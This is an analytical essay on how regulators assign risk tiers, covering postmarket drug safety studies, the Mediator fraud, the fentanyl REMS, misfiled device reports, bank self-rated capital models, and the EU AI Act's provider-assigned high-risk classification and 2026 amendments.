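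Mooghali and colleagues followed 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA took at least one safety action on 36 of them (69%), and the median time to the first action was 2.2 years. Most of the actions were new warnings and precautions on the label. Six drugs got a new boxed warning, the FDA's most prominent kind, and two left the market for safety reasons. But the study had no comparison group, and safety actions are also common for other drugs. *Association of expedited review programmes with postmarketing safety events of new drugs*, by Zhu and Liu (2022), covers all 338 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2007 to 2017, and 93% of them had some safety event by April 2021. That paper counts a wide range of label changes as safety events, so its 93% is not directly comparable to the 69% for cancer drugs.

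Zhu and Liu compare the FDA's approval routes, including its four programmes for speeding up promising drugs. A drug can qualify for several of these programmes. They calculated hazard ratios, which compare how quickly events occur in two groups, with 1 meaning no difference. They counted an event as serious if it was a safety-related withdrawal, a new or substantially revised boxed warning, a public safety alert or a new REMS. Accelerated approval had a hazard ratio of 1.18 for a first serious event, but the confidence interval ran from 0.55 to 2.51, so the risk could be roughly halved or more than doubled. Drugs in three or more programmes had a ratio of 4.16 (1.69 to 10.22) compared with drugs in none. Drugs in only one programme, usually faster review, had fewer safety events of any kind than drugs in none.

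Zhu and Liu offer the reasonable explanation that faster review changes how long the FDA spends reading the evidence, while the other programmes can change how much evidence a company collects. But only 44 drugs were in three or more programmes, and the results for some smaller groups are too imprecise to use. For rare-disease drugs with accelerated approval, the confidence interval for the estimated interaction ran from 2.4 to 234.

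Other studies disagree about whether the approval route predicts later safety problems, partly because they count different outcomes. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reports on a study of 222 drugs approved by the FDA from 2001 to 2010, in which drugs with accelerated approval had more withdrawals, boxed warnings and public safety alerts. Hagan, Ender and colleagues (2021), in *Risk for Postmarket Black Box Warnings in FDA-Approved Monoclonal Antibodies*, examined 83 antibody drugs and found no link between the approval route and later boxed warnings. However, 63% of the antibody drugs with accelerated approval received a safety warning of some kind, compared with 34% of the rest.

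The antibody study is weak evidence that the approval route is unrelated to serious harm. Only 13 of the drugs got a boxed warning after approval, too few to reveal a moderate difference. Hagan and colleagues also left out drugs no longer on the market, including three withdrawn for safety reasons, which excluded some of the worst outcomes. Together, these studies suggest that fast approval modestly predicts later warnings but doesn't reliably predict the most serious ones.

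### Whether known danger predicts more

The FDA's explicit judgements of danger look like better predictors. In Zhu and Liu's study, drugs that needed a REMS at approval had a hazard ratio of 3.29 (1.84 to 5.88) for a first serious event. *Postmarketing safety of orphan drugs* (Fan, Chan and colleagues, 2022) followed 214 orphan drugs, which are mostly for rare diseases, and found that 69% had a safety-related label change. Drugs with a boxed warning at approval had a hazard ratio of 8.05 for a later severe event, meaning a withdrawal, a suspension or a change involving a boxed warning.

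Part of that second result follows from the definition of a severe event, which includes the FDA strengthening an existing boxed warning. That cannot happen to a drug without one, yet it accounted for 23 of the 31 drugs with severe events. Only eight drugs got new boxed warnings. Zhu and Liu also counted major revisions of existing boxed warnings, so their REMS result may have the same problem to a lesser degree. Hagan and colleagues, who counted each new warning inside a box separately, found no link between having a boxed warning at approval and getting another one later.

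The tier and the outcome are also not independent. The FDA decides which drugs need a REMS, monitors those drugs, and later decides whether to issue a stronger warning. It may act sooner on a drug it already considers risky.

How long a drug should stay in a higher tier depends partly on when later warnings come. Three-quarters of the first safety actions in the accelerated-approval study came within 3.8 years, so a five-year watch like the EU's would have covered most of them. But in Zhu and Liu's data, over a quarter of the new or revised boxed warnings came more than 5.6 years after approval, and the real share is probably higher because they followed the typical drug for less than eight years. A fixed five-year term is therefore better suited to catching first safety actions than boxed warnings.

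### Wrong tiers and risks nobody could have known

A regulator chose the wrong tier only if the evidence it had at approval, or could reasonably have demanded, already justified closer scrutiny, so a later warning doesn't prove that the tier was wrong.

Hagan and colleagues found that 14 of the 19 new boxed warnings concerned a danger that an earlier label had mentioned less prominently, typically 3.6 years before. The FDA knew of these dangers and may have been slow to react, or the evidence may have taken that long to accumulate. We can't tell which from the dates alone. The other five warnings had no such precursor. All five date from 2001 to 2006, which may mean that regulators and manufacturers have since learned what harms antibodies can cause.

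One of the five was for natalizumab, a treatment for multiple sclerosis and Crohn's disease. Some patients developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a rare and often fatal brain infection that doctors had not previously seen with an antibody drug. It's hard to see how any tier assignment could have anticipated it. Afterwards, the FDA watched for PML in other antibodies, and the risk became a reason to put similar drugs in a higher tier. Every later boxed warning for PML followed a milder warning. Ocrelizumab, another multiple sclerosis drug, carried a PML warning from its approval in 2017, although no case had occurred in its trials.

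Other surprises were avoidable. *Expedited approval of cancer drugs without randomized controlled trials* (Shepshelovich and Amir, 2018) reports that cancer drugs the FDA approved for a use without a randomised trial were more likely to need later label changes for common side effects. A randomised trial would probably have revealed many of these. The FDA had accepted this gap in knowledge so that patients could get the drugs sooner. That may be the right choice for patients with no other treatment, but the missing evidence is a reason to monitor the drugs more closely.

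Some FDA officials have drawn a more pessimistic conclusion. Schick, Miller and colleagues (2017) found in *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals* that a boxed warning at approval and priority review were both associated with a later boxed warning or safety withdrawal, but that most other easily quantified information, such as the number of patients in the trials, was not. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports that the study covered more than 200 drugs, of which 11 left the market for safety reasons and 30 got later boxed warnings. Schick and colleagues infer that these later events "are not discernible during a pre-marketing review". This goes further than their evidence, because a careful reader of the trial data might notice a suspicious pattern that the number of patients can't reveal.

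Regulators may be able to predict the direction of their errors about drug safety even when they can't predict which drugs will cause harm. *Longitudinal changes in the relative toxicity of FDA-approved oncology therapeutics* (2026) compares early and later reports of the same cancer drug trials and finds that the early reports tended to underestimate how much more harmful the new drug was than the comparison treatment. If this holds generally, regulators should assume that a new drug is somewhat more dangerous than its trials suggest and choose its risk tier accordingly. The paper also calls for scheduling safety reviews by how much a drug has been used instead of by how many years have passed. Otherwise, a drug that few patients take could leave a five-year watch list with little evidence about its safety.

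### Lists that grow but rarely shrink

A risk management plan should record what a regulator learns as a drug is used. Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka (2025), in *Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns*, compared the first plans for 38 drugs approved in Japan in the 2014 fiscal year with the plans in force eight years later.

| Safety concern | At approval | Newly added | Upgraded from potential to identified | Removed | After eight years |
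|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identified risks | 155 | 29 | +14 | 0 | 198 |
| Potential risks | 119 | 20 | −14 | 0 | 125 |
| Missing information | 59 | 3 | 0 | 7 | 55 |
| Total | 333 | 52 | 0 | 7 | 378 |

The average number of identified risks per plan rose from 4.08 to 5.21. The 29 new risks had not appeared in the first plans even as suspicions, so the initial assessment had missed them, whether or not anyone could have foreseen them. Regulators and companies confirmed 14 of the 119 potential risks and dismissed none, leaving 105 unresolved after eight years.

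This is partly because Japan's guideline defines when to add an identified risk but not when to remove one. The EU's 2017 guidance allows removal, and companies there shortened their lists. The same drug's list could therefore grow in Japan and shrink in Europe even if its actual risk were the same in both. A list that only grows also becomes less useful for setting priorities, because old, well-managed concerns stay on it alongside new ones.

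Most of the new concerns were added for drugs that gained further approved uses. These 15 drugs averaged 2.73 new concerns each, compared with 0.48 for the other 23, and account for about 41 of the 52 additions. The figures don't show whether these drugs became riskier or were examined more closely. The additions may reflect tier drift, since a new use brings new kinds of patients, but a new use also brings more patients and another occasion to revise the plan.

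Trials for the new uses supplied the evidence for only 13 of the 52 additions. Ishiguro and colleagues attribute the other 39 to routine safety monitoring and follow-up studies. This split is uncertain because companies don't publish the reasons for most changes, and the researchers assumed that an addition came from monitoring whenever the review report did not mention a trial.

### What health records can add

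Many of the 105 unresolved risks may have stayed unresolved because companies often ran studies without a control group. Ishiguro and colleagues report that about 80% of the additional safety activities in Japan are studies of this kind. If 20 of 10,000 patients taking a drug have a stroke, such a study can't show how many would have had one without the drug. Ishiguro and colleagues recommend using Japan's growing health databases to make the comparison.

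In active surveillance, analysts search medical records or insurance claims for everyone who took a drug, whether or not a doctor suspected a reaction, and compare them with similar patients who took something else. Suppose 50 of 100,000 people taking a new painkiller have a heart attack, compared with 25 of 100,000 similar people taking an older one. If only 6% of these heart attacks were reported, the regulator would receive about three reports for the new drug and one or two for the old, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the records capture every heart attack, the estimated risk is twice as high with the new drug, with a confidence interval for the ratio of about 1.2 to 3.2, and chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

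Unlike voluntary reports, the records supply the number of people who took the drug and a comparison group. AI incident databases usually lack both. A developer's usage logs could show how many people used a system, but someone would still have to find out what happened to them afterwards.

Active surveillance can mislead because doctors may give the new painkiller to sicker patients, who would have had more heart attacks on any drug, and analysts can adjust only for differences that appear in the records. It also needs many users. If 2,000 people take a rare-disease drug, a reaction that affects 1 in 1,700 will probably occur once or twice, or not at all. Zhu and Liu recommend active surveillance especially for drugs that reach the market on less evidence, but they did not test whether it would have found the harms in their study sooner. Analysts also usually have to choose in advance which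 illnesses to look for, so the earliest warning of something as unexpected as the first PML cases is still likely to come from a doctor who notices something odd and reports it.

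## Gaming and failed enforcement of risk classifications

Health records can reveal harm that doctors never report, but they don't ensure that a company describes its drug honestly or that a regulator acts on what it learns. There is little direct evidence of gaming in trial monitoring. None of the monitoring studies described above tested whether sponsors understate a trial's risk to get a lighter monitoring plan, or whether sites adjust their data to avoid setting off a trigger. Better evidence comes from medicines, medical devices and banks, where it was possible to compare what a company told the regulator with what it knew or with what happened later.

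These cases involve three failures. A company may describe a product misleadingly, so that the regulator puts it in the wrong tier. A report of harm may be filed under the wrong heading, so that nobody reads it closely. Or the tier may be correct and its duties strict, but nobody enforces them. The first is gaming if the company meant to mislead, the second may be gaming or a clerical mistake, and the third can happen without deception. They need different remedies, because auditing what companies submit won't help an agency that already has the facts and doesn't act on them.

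### Mediator and the drugs it resembled

The French company Servier sold benfluorex as Mediator from 1976 to 2009, officially for people with diabetes or high blood fats. The body turns benfluorex into norfenfluramine, which it also makes from fenfluramine and dexfenfluramine, two appetite suppressants that Servier sold as Pondéral and Isoméride. Both appetite suppressants can cause pulmonary arterial hypertension, a dangerous rise in pressure in the arteries of the lungs. They left the market in 1997 after doctors linked them to damaged heart valves, but Mediator stayed on sale in France for another 12 years.

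The Paris appeal court traced how this happened in a 1,101-page judgment. *Mediator disaster* (2024) translates excerpts chosen by Prescrire International, a drug bulletin that welcomed the verdict. In the 1960s, Servier's researchers set out to find a new appetite suppressant without Pondéral's sedating effect, and the 1967 patent application mentioned the drug's effect on appetite. In November 1969 the company decided to stop using the word "anorexiant" and to present the drug as a treatment for disorders of fat and sugar metabolism. By then Servier had observed weight loss in patients, but the effect on metabolism was still a hypothesis. The company already had an appetite suppressant to sell, and the court found that a metabolic drug promised better prices and longer courses of treatment.

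When Servier applied for authorisation of benfluorex in 1973, it left out the studies that openly described an effect on appetite. Its expert reports included data from some of those studies, but with the references to appetite-suppressing doses and the table rows about amphetamine removed. When regulators asked how benfluorex was related to fenfluramine, the company didn't mention norfenfluramine. A 1993 study found that normal doses of the two drugs produced identical levels of norfenfluramine in the blood, but Servier did not volunteer this result, even when it applied to renew the authorisation in 1997.

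The description continued to mislead people long after approval. From 1989, France began receiving reports of pulmonary arterial hypertension in patients who had taken Mediator with other drugs. Each time, the assessors mainly blamed Isoméride, although some patients had taken Mediator for longer. The court thought this was probably because nobody saw Mediator as an appetite suppressant. Misclassification therefore reduced the scrutiny Mediator received and gave assessors a reason to discount evidence that might have corrected the classification.

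Servier's own chronology covers the later events. The French medicines agency opened an investigation in 1998. The first cases of valve disease and lung hypertension in patients on Mediator followed in 1999, and the court held that two cases in which Mediator was the only drug should have made withdrawal inevitable. Servier stopped selling it in Spain and Italy in 2003, for what the company calls commercial and industrial reasons. In 2005 the national drug-safety committee decided that the cases of lung hypertension were not a significant signal. The agency authorised two generic versions in 2008 and did not suspend the drug until November 2009. *Pharmacovigilance in perspective* (Alomar, Palaian and colleagues, 2019) recounts that by then Irène Frachon, a chest physician, had compared patients with and without valve disease and found an association with benfluorex. In 2010 the agency estimated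 that the drug had caused 500 deaths.

Concealment explains only part of this delay. Prescrire International reproduces the chemical structures of amphetamine, fenfluramine and benfluorex that a small French medical journal, *Pratiques*, printed in 1977 to show how alike they were. Any chemist at the agency could have made the same comparison. By 1999 the agency also had an open investigation and its first clear cases, and two related drugs had been withdrawn. The case began with a misleading description of Mediator, but in the drug's last decade the agency also failed to act. The trial court held the agency partly responsible in 2021 and fined it €303,000, a penalty reported by Le Quotidien du Médecin.

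### What the French courts decided

The trial court convicted Servier in March 2021 of aggravated deception, involuntary manslaughter and involuntary injury. It acquitted the company of defrauding the health insurers and ruled that too much time had passed to prosecute it for obtaining the authorisation improperly.

On 20 December 2023, after 99 days of hearings, the Cour d'appel de Paris (2023) upheld the earlier convictions and added the two missing ones. It found that Mediator's effect on appetite was weak but indisputable, that the company had knowingly hidden it from the start, and that Servier had obtained the 1974 authorisation and every renewal up to 2007 by fraud. In the court's view, the company should have warned the agency, doctors and patients about lung hypertension from 1995 and about valve disease from 1997 at the latest. The court fined six Servier companies a total of €9.2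 million and ordered them to repay €415.6 million to health insurers. It gave Jean-Philippe Seta, formerly the company's second-in-command, a four-year sentence, with three years suspended and one to be served at home with an electronic tag. He and Servier appealed to France's highest court, which had not yet ruled when Prescrire International published its excerpts.

Alomar and colleagues report that Mediator earned Servier €20 million a year in its last 15 years of sales. The fine was less than six months of that income and came 14 years after sales stopped. The repayment is a stronger deterrent because it exceeds the roughly €300 million earned over those 15 years. By July 2026, Servier had also offered 4,549 patients a total of €293.4 million in compensation. But a company deciding in 1997 whether to disclose an awkward study would have had to discount all these sums for the chance of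 never being caught and for a delay of a quarter of a century.

### Fast-acting fentanyl in a strict tier

The risk classification of fast-acting fentanyl was correct. The drug comes in tablets, lozenges and sprays that patients absorb through the lining of the mouth or nose, and it is 50 to 100 times as powerful as morphine. The FDA approved it only for cancer patients who have sudden bursts of pain and are opioid-tolerant, meaning they already take opioids around the clock. In people who are not opioid-tolerant, even a small dose can stop breathing.

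The FDA therefore approved one of its strictest safety programmes, a REMS, for the whole class in December 2011. Doctors and pharmacies had to complete training and enrol, patients had to sign an agreement with their doctor, and distributors could ship only to enrolled pharmacies. The manufacturers ran the programme jointly and reported to the FDA each year.

*Assessment of the FDA Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy* (Rollman, Heyward and colleagues, 2019) reconstructs what happened next from 4,877 pages of FDA documents, obtained through a freedom of information request and then an appeal. For the first three years, the reports relied heavily on surveys of what people knew, and the results looked good. After a year, 87% of the doctors surveyed knew that patients without opioid tolerance must not take the drugs, above the agreed pass mark of 65%. However, each survey closed after roughly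 300 replies, and only about 6% of the doctors invited over the years had answered by then. The FDA had also set no numerical target for reducing harm.

In 2015 the FDA asked the manufacturers to check insurance claims, which record what patients received. The analysis arrived that December, four years after the programme was approved, and classed 12,916 of 25,322 patients (51%) as not opioid-tolerant. A year later, the figure ranged from 35% to 55% depending on the product. The programme's rules allowed the manufacturers to warn, suspend or remove doctors who prescribed to such patients. By the five-year report, they had not identified any doctor doing this or removed any for inappropriate prescribing.

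The manufacturers found no violations because they relied on the programme's own records, calls to its helpline, and events that companies or contractors passed on, none of which would routinely show what other opioids a patient had been taking. The claims data would show this, but nobody used them to follow up individual doctors. Even if the claims analysis was badly wrong and only 1% of the patients it flagged lacked tolerance, the compliance checks would still have missed about 129 patients.

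The FDA also loosened one of the rules after manufacturers and doctors complained that the programme restricted clinical judgement. The agreement that doctors signed had included the statement "My patient is opioid tolerant". The FDA changed this so that doctors only confirmed that they understood the definition of tolerance. An inspector could check the original statement against the patient's prescriptions, but the new one is almost impossible to prove false.

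Doctors who prescribed fast-acting fentanyl had a lot of paperwork, but they did not face the frequent inspections or large fines that the heavy group faces in Harrington's model. The maker of Subsys, a fentanyl spray, was in the programme but worked directly against it. In May 2019 a jury convicted company executives of bribing doctors to prescribe the spray for unapproved uses.

### Whether the fentanyl programme did any good

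Rollman and colleagues had no figure from before the programme began, so we can't conclude from their 51% that it failed to change prescribing. *Association of a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy Program* (Fleischman, Auth and colleagues, 2019) provides a baseline, using 2010 to 2014 claims from Medicare, the US public insurance scheme for older and disabled people. Before the programme, about 30% of first prescriptions for fast-acting fentanyl went to patients without known opioid tolerance. That share dropped by roughly a fifth when the programme started and then kept falling by about 2% a month. Taken at face value, these estimates imply a share of around 10% by the end of 2014.

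One in ten is hard to reconcile with the manufacturers' 51% a year later. The patient groups differed, but the definitions of tolerance probably matter too. Fleischman and colleagues counted a patient as tolerant if the average dose was high enough in any one of five periods, ranging from the previous week to the previous 90 days. The manufacturers looked for a sufficient supply covering the seven days before the prescription, a test more patients would fail. The US health department's watchdog, the HHS Office of Inspector General (2020), gives a third figure in *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*. It reports 42% for the same four-year report, counting patients when they first received one of the drugs.

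Other effects were weaker. Total prescribing fell by 27% when the programme began, then started rising again after about a year, with fewer doctors writing more prescriptions each. About 72% of the prescriptions went to patients with no cancer diagnosis that year, and that share did not clearly change in the main analysis. Doctors may legally prescribe outside the approved use, but the programme trained them not to do so with these drugs.

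Fleischman's team included staff from the FDA and the agency that runs Medicare. Their type of study also can't rule out other causes, such as growing alarm about opioids, but it is the best evidence that the strict tier achieved something. Taking the two studies together, the most likely explanation is that enrolment and training reduced the most dangerous prescribing among Medicare patients, while the part of the programme meant to find and remove careless doctors did nothing.

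### Missing data and weak powers

The problems extended beyond fentanyl. In 2013 the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data* reviewed manufacturers' assessments of 49 REMS programmes. Nearly half of the assessments lacked information the FDA had asked for, and ten were late. The FDA judged that seven of the 49 had met all their goals. It had no reliable method for measuring whether a programme worked, and it could request but not require specific data on effectiveness from companies.

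The FDA was also slow, missing its own 60-day target for reviewing assessments in every case but one. By 2020 the target was six months, and the inspector general found that the agency was missing that too for a second programme, covering long-acting opioids such as slow-release oxycodone. The FDA took more than a year to tell the manufacturers that the methods in their three-year report were inadequate. Their next report, due five weeks later, used the same methods.

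That second programme also shows how a regulator can replace an important goal with one that is easier to measure. Its original goal was to reduce overdoses, addiction and deaths. The manufacturers reported that harm was falling, but the FDA found that it had been falling since before the programme started and could not tell whether the programme had contributed. In 2018 the agency changed the goal to educating doctors. The programme's record on education was also poor. Training was voluntary, and by the three-year report the companies had trained 37,512 prescribers, against a target of 80,000. They also reached less than half of the targets for the next two years.

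As of September 2019, the FDA had not found any violations of either opioid programme. It could impose fines or declare a drug misbranded, which can stop its sale. But the inspector general considered these measures impractical for simple violations, partly because they could cut off patients who need the drug, and recommended that the FDA seek a quicker way to fine companies. If a regulator's only penalties are too drastic for ordinary breaches, it will seldom use them, and companies can anticipate this.

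The HHS Office of Inspector General's tracker now lists this recommendation as implemented. But the recommendation was that the FDA seek the power, so the entry doesn't show that Congress granted it.

### Deaths filed as malfunctions

US manufacturers must tell the FDA when a medical device may have contributed to a death or serious injury, or has malfunctioned in a way that could contribute to one. Whoever files the report chooses its category. FDA staff individually review the reports filed as deaths, but not all the others.

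In *Reporting of Death in US Food and Drug Administration Medical Device Adverse Event Reports in Categories Other Than Death* (2021), Lalani, Kunwar and colleagues used software to search the reports' written descriptions for phrases suggesting that the patient had died, and compared the results with the category chosen on each form. They estimated that about 31,500 reports up to April 2020 described a death but were filed as an injury, a malfunction or something else, roughly one in six of the deaths they identified.

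The effect of filing a report in the wrong category depends on how many other reports are in that category. Everhart, Karaca-Mandic and colleagues (2025), in *Late adverse event reporting from medical device manufacturers to the US Food and Drug Administration*, counted more than 4.4 million first reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Only 13,587 were filed as deaths, or about 340 a month, which a team of reviewers can read. About 2.9 million were filed as malfunctions, or some 72,000 a month, which is too many for the team to read. A death misfiled as a malfunction is therefore grouped with about 200 times as many reports as one filed correctly.

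The category is in effect a risk tier for the report itself, and the person who assigns it is often the one with the most to lose from a close reading. Moving a report of a death into a less serious category also removes it from the device's death count, so the device would look safer to an analyst who looks only at the totals.

Everhart and colleagues mainly studied delay. Manufacturers generally have 30 days to report an event after learning of it, and they met that deadline for 71% of the reports. Another 4.5% arrived late but within six months of the company learning of the event, and 9% arrived later than that. Most of the rest had missing or invalid dates, so it was impossible to tell whether they were late. Three manufacturers accounted for more than half of the late reports. Until it arrives, a late report can do the same damage as a miscoded one, because doctors keep using the device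 and the FDA has one less reason to investigate.

### Banks that rated their own loans

In banking, unlike in the medical cases, researchers can compare a numerical risk estimate for each loan with how the loan turned out. A bank must fund part of its lending with its own capital so that it can absorb losses. Under the older rules, the regulator set the amount by broad category. From 2007, the international standard Basel II let banks use their own models instead, once a supervisor had approved them. The bank would estimate the chance that each borrower defaults within a year, and riskier loans would need more capital.

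This gives banks a strong reason to estimate a low chance of default. Under the Basel formula, a typical company loan of €100 needs about €7.40 of capital if the bank estimates the chance of default at 1%, and about €5.60 if it estimates 0.5%. (This assumes the bank would lose 45% of the loan in a default and the loan runs for two and a half years.) Lowering the estimate by half a percentage point therefore frees about a quarter of the capital, even though the borrower is as risky as before.

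In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested whether German banks responded to this incentive. Banks moved their loans to the new system in stages, so for several years some loans were under the banks' own models while others were still under the fixed categories. Detailed loan records let the researchers compare the two.

Banks systematically understated the risk of the loans they rated themselves. In a 2016 working version of the paper, their estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below actual default rates. The rules were supposed to make capital follow risk more closely, but loans made under the models defaulted more often than loans under the fixed categories and still required less capital. Large banks, which could afford to build models, saw their capital requirements fall and expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that stayed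 with the fixed categories.

### Innocent explanations

A wrong classification doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive, and the evidence of intent varies a great deal between these cases.

The evidence from the German banks is the closest thing here to a direct measurement of gaming. The financial crisis began shortly after the new rules did, so even models built in good faith on calmer years would have underestimated defaults. But a recession alone doesn't explain why the self-rated loans defaulted more often than the others while needing less capital. Two further findings point to intent. Banks charged higher interest on the self-rated loans, which suggests that their loan officers knew about the risk that the models left out. Banks that stood to gain more also understated risk more, which wouldn't be expected if the errors were honest. However, the banks were not randomly assigned to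 a system, and they had some say in which loans moved first, so other differences between the loans may explain part of the gap.

The device reports are much more ambiguous. Someone who files a death as a malfunction may believe that the patient died of the underlying illness, which is often true of very sick patients. A hospital may also file its report while the patient is alive and never correct the category. Lalani and colleagues could establish that a report described a death, but not why the person filing it chose another category. The late reports could be innocent too. A manufacturer that reviews old complaints and finds thousands it should have reported will, if it is honest, file a burst of very late reports. The concentration of late reports in three companies fits this explanation as well as it fits deliberate delay. To distinguish honest review from deliberate delay, the FDA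 would need to compare the companies' internal complaint files with the reports they submitted.

Some fentanyl patients who appeared not to be opioid-tolerant may have been taking opioids that the insurer never paid for, such as tablets from a hospital stay. The FDA had similar doubts and in 2017 asked the manufacturers to validate the method for identifying tolerance. About nine in ten doctors in the surveys knew the rule on tolerance, which suggests that ignorance was not the main problem. In the four-year survey, 34% openly said they prescribed the drugs for long-term pain in patients without cancer, usually because the drugs worked well or quickly or because other drugs had failed. These doctors disagreed with the rule or thought their patient was an exception, and they faced no consequences.

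Seta told the appeal judges that Servier had made a serious error in assessing the risk but had never wanted to hide it, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. Misjudgement could explain the slow reaction to early cases, especially since the agency's own experts also saw no significant signal in 2005. But it can't easily explain why awkward passages were cut from expert reports. The courts had internal memos and witnesses under oath, which researchers nearly always lack, yet neither court found that Servier had deliberately breached a specific safety duty.

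### What invites gaming

Letting a company supply the input that decides its own tier most clearly invites gaming, and the EU's AI Act does this for many systems. Servier chose how to describe its drug, German banks estimated their own default rates, and device makers choose the category of their reports. Self-assessment is hard to avoid, because the company usually knows the product best. It becomes dangerous when nobody checks the input against a source that the company doesn't control. The French agency approved a drug based on edited expert reports, and the FDA took three years to ask for claims data on fentanyl.

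Sharp cut-offs also tempt people to misclassify, because a small change in how a case is described can make a large difference to the scrutiny it gets. The line between a death and a malfunction is one such cut-off. But the bank case shows that removing cut-offs doesn't remove the incentive. The Basel formula is smooth, so every small reduction in the risk estimate lowers the capital a bank must hold, and a bank can slightly understate the risk of thousands of loans without any one of them looking suspicious. With a cut-off, an inspector at least knows to look at the cases just below it.

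The best demonstration comes from factory inspections in the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year field experiment (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms in India*, 2013). Factories had to pay a private auditor of their choice to measure their pollution. These auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit, while independent measurements showed that the true levels were typically higher.

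### Remedies with some evidence behind them

The Gujarat experiment also tested a remedy, and its test is the strongest discussed here. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had independent engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings. Auditors in this group were 80% less likely to report a factory as compliant when it wasn't, and the factories responded by cutting their pollution. Because the researchers combined these changes, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the risk of a new drug or an AI model.

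Comparing a company's claims with later outcomes has often exposed problems. Default records showed that the banks had been optimistic, and insurance claims showed who was receiving fentanyl. In both cases, the companies had not prepared the records for this purpose. But exposing a problem is only useful if someone acts on it. The FDA knew about the 51% from the end of 2015 but did not require substantial changes until March 2019.

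Those changes are more promising than the original rules. A doctor must document a patient's opioid tolerance with every outpatient prescription, and a register tracks every outpatient who takes the drugs. This replaces a general promise with a record that someone can check. The FDA created the register because the manufacturers' data were poor, so it should at least show whether the programme is working. But the new goals no longer state that only appropriate patients should receive the drugs, and the inspector general worried that doctors might take this as permission to prescribe them more widely.

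Bank regulators limited how much a bank can gain by underestimating its risk. Under reforms agreed in 2017, a bank that uses its own models must hold capital against at least 72.5% of the risk-weighted assets that the standard method would give. A bank can still underestimate its risk, but estimates below this floor don't further reduce the capital it must hold. The drawback is that a bank with truly safe loans must hold more capital than it needs. An equivalent for other tiered schemes would be a minimum level of oversight that no self-assessment can reduce.

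## How current AI rules assign tiers

Most AI rules require less outside approval than the rules for German banks, which could rate their own loans only after a supervisor had approved their models. In the EU, the company that builds an AI system usually decides its tier, and no official has to agree beforehand. Two US states sort developers by computing power and revenue. The leading AI companies also set tiers for their own models, based on what the models can do in tests.

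| Scheme | What gets a tier | Who assigns it | Evidence | Oversight that follows | What reopens the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk uses | A system, by its intended use | The provider | Its own written assessment | Risk management, documentation, monitoring, incident reports | A new purpose, a substantial modification or an official check |
| EU, general-purpose models | A model | The law presumes it, or the Commission decides | Training compute, capabilities, number of users | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | A Commission decision or a provider's request |
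| California and New York | A developer and its models | The developer, applying the legal test | Training compute and revenue | A published safety framework, incident reports | Crossing a threshold |
| Company frameworks | A model | The company's leadership | Capability tests and expert judgement | Stronger security and limits on use | A more capable model or a new way of deploying it |

### High-risk uses in the EU

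The European Commission's *AI Act* overview sets out the Act's four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, such as social scoring. The newest ban, on systems that generate child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, took effect on 2 December 2026. High-risk systems are the next level and must meet detailed requirements. For some others, such as chatbots, the main duty is to tell people they are dealing with AI, and the rest have almost no duties.

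A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a lift or a medical device, or because of what people use it for. The product rule applies if the AI is the product itself or one of its safety components, and if product law requires an outside body to assess that product. Annex III lists the high-risk uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current wording.

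Classification depends on the system's "intended purpose", which the Act defines as the use the provider specifies in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, stresses that the provider is responsible for describing this purpose clearly. The provider's description therefore affects how an AI system is classified, roughly as Servier's description of Mediator affected how that drug was classified.

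Article 6(3) then allows a provider to exempt a system even though its use is on the list. The system must pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, and must meet at least one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it.
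- It does preparatory work for an assessment on the list.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict how well they will do their job. Software that puts job applications into a standard format might therefore qualify for the exemption, but software that ranks the applicants would not.

A provider that claims the exemption in Article 6 must write down its assessment before the system goes on sale, register the system in an EU database, and give the assessment to a national authority on request. Nobody has to approve the exemption, and Article 6 sets no date for reviewing it.

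If the provider accepts the high-risk tier, it must manage risks throughout the system's life and keep technical documentation. It must also run post-market monitoring, actively collecting data on how the system performs in use and checking that it still complies. It has 15 days to report a serious incident, 10 if someone has died, and two if the incident is widespread or seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. Providers of exempted systems don't have these duties, which makes a wrong exemption harder to discover.

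Even in the high-risk tier, providers in seven of the eight areas assess their own compliance without an outside body. In the remaining area, biometrics, systems need an outside assessment unless the provider has fully applied recognised technical standards.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed these rules when it took effect on 27 July 2026, shortly before most of them were due to apply.

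| Rule | Original Act | After the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses on the list | Apply from 2 August 2026 | Apply from 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Applies from 2 August 2027 | Applies from 2 August 2028 |
| Database entry for an exempted system | Names the condition claimed and summarises the grounds | Names the condition claimed |
| Plan for post-market monitoring | Binding template | Voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027 |
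| AI in machinery | The Act's own requirements | Equivalent requirements under machinery law, due by 2 August 2028 |

Providers must still register exempted systems. The Commission had proposed dropping this duty, but the final regulation keeps it and describes registration as crucial for market surveillance and public accountability. The database entry will show which condition for exemption a provider claims, such as that the system performs a narrow procedural task, but not the provider's reasons for claiming it. Entries for law enforcement, migration and border control are in a restricted section and also omit the condition.

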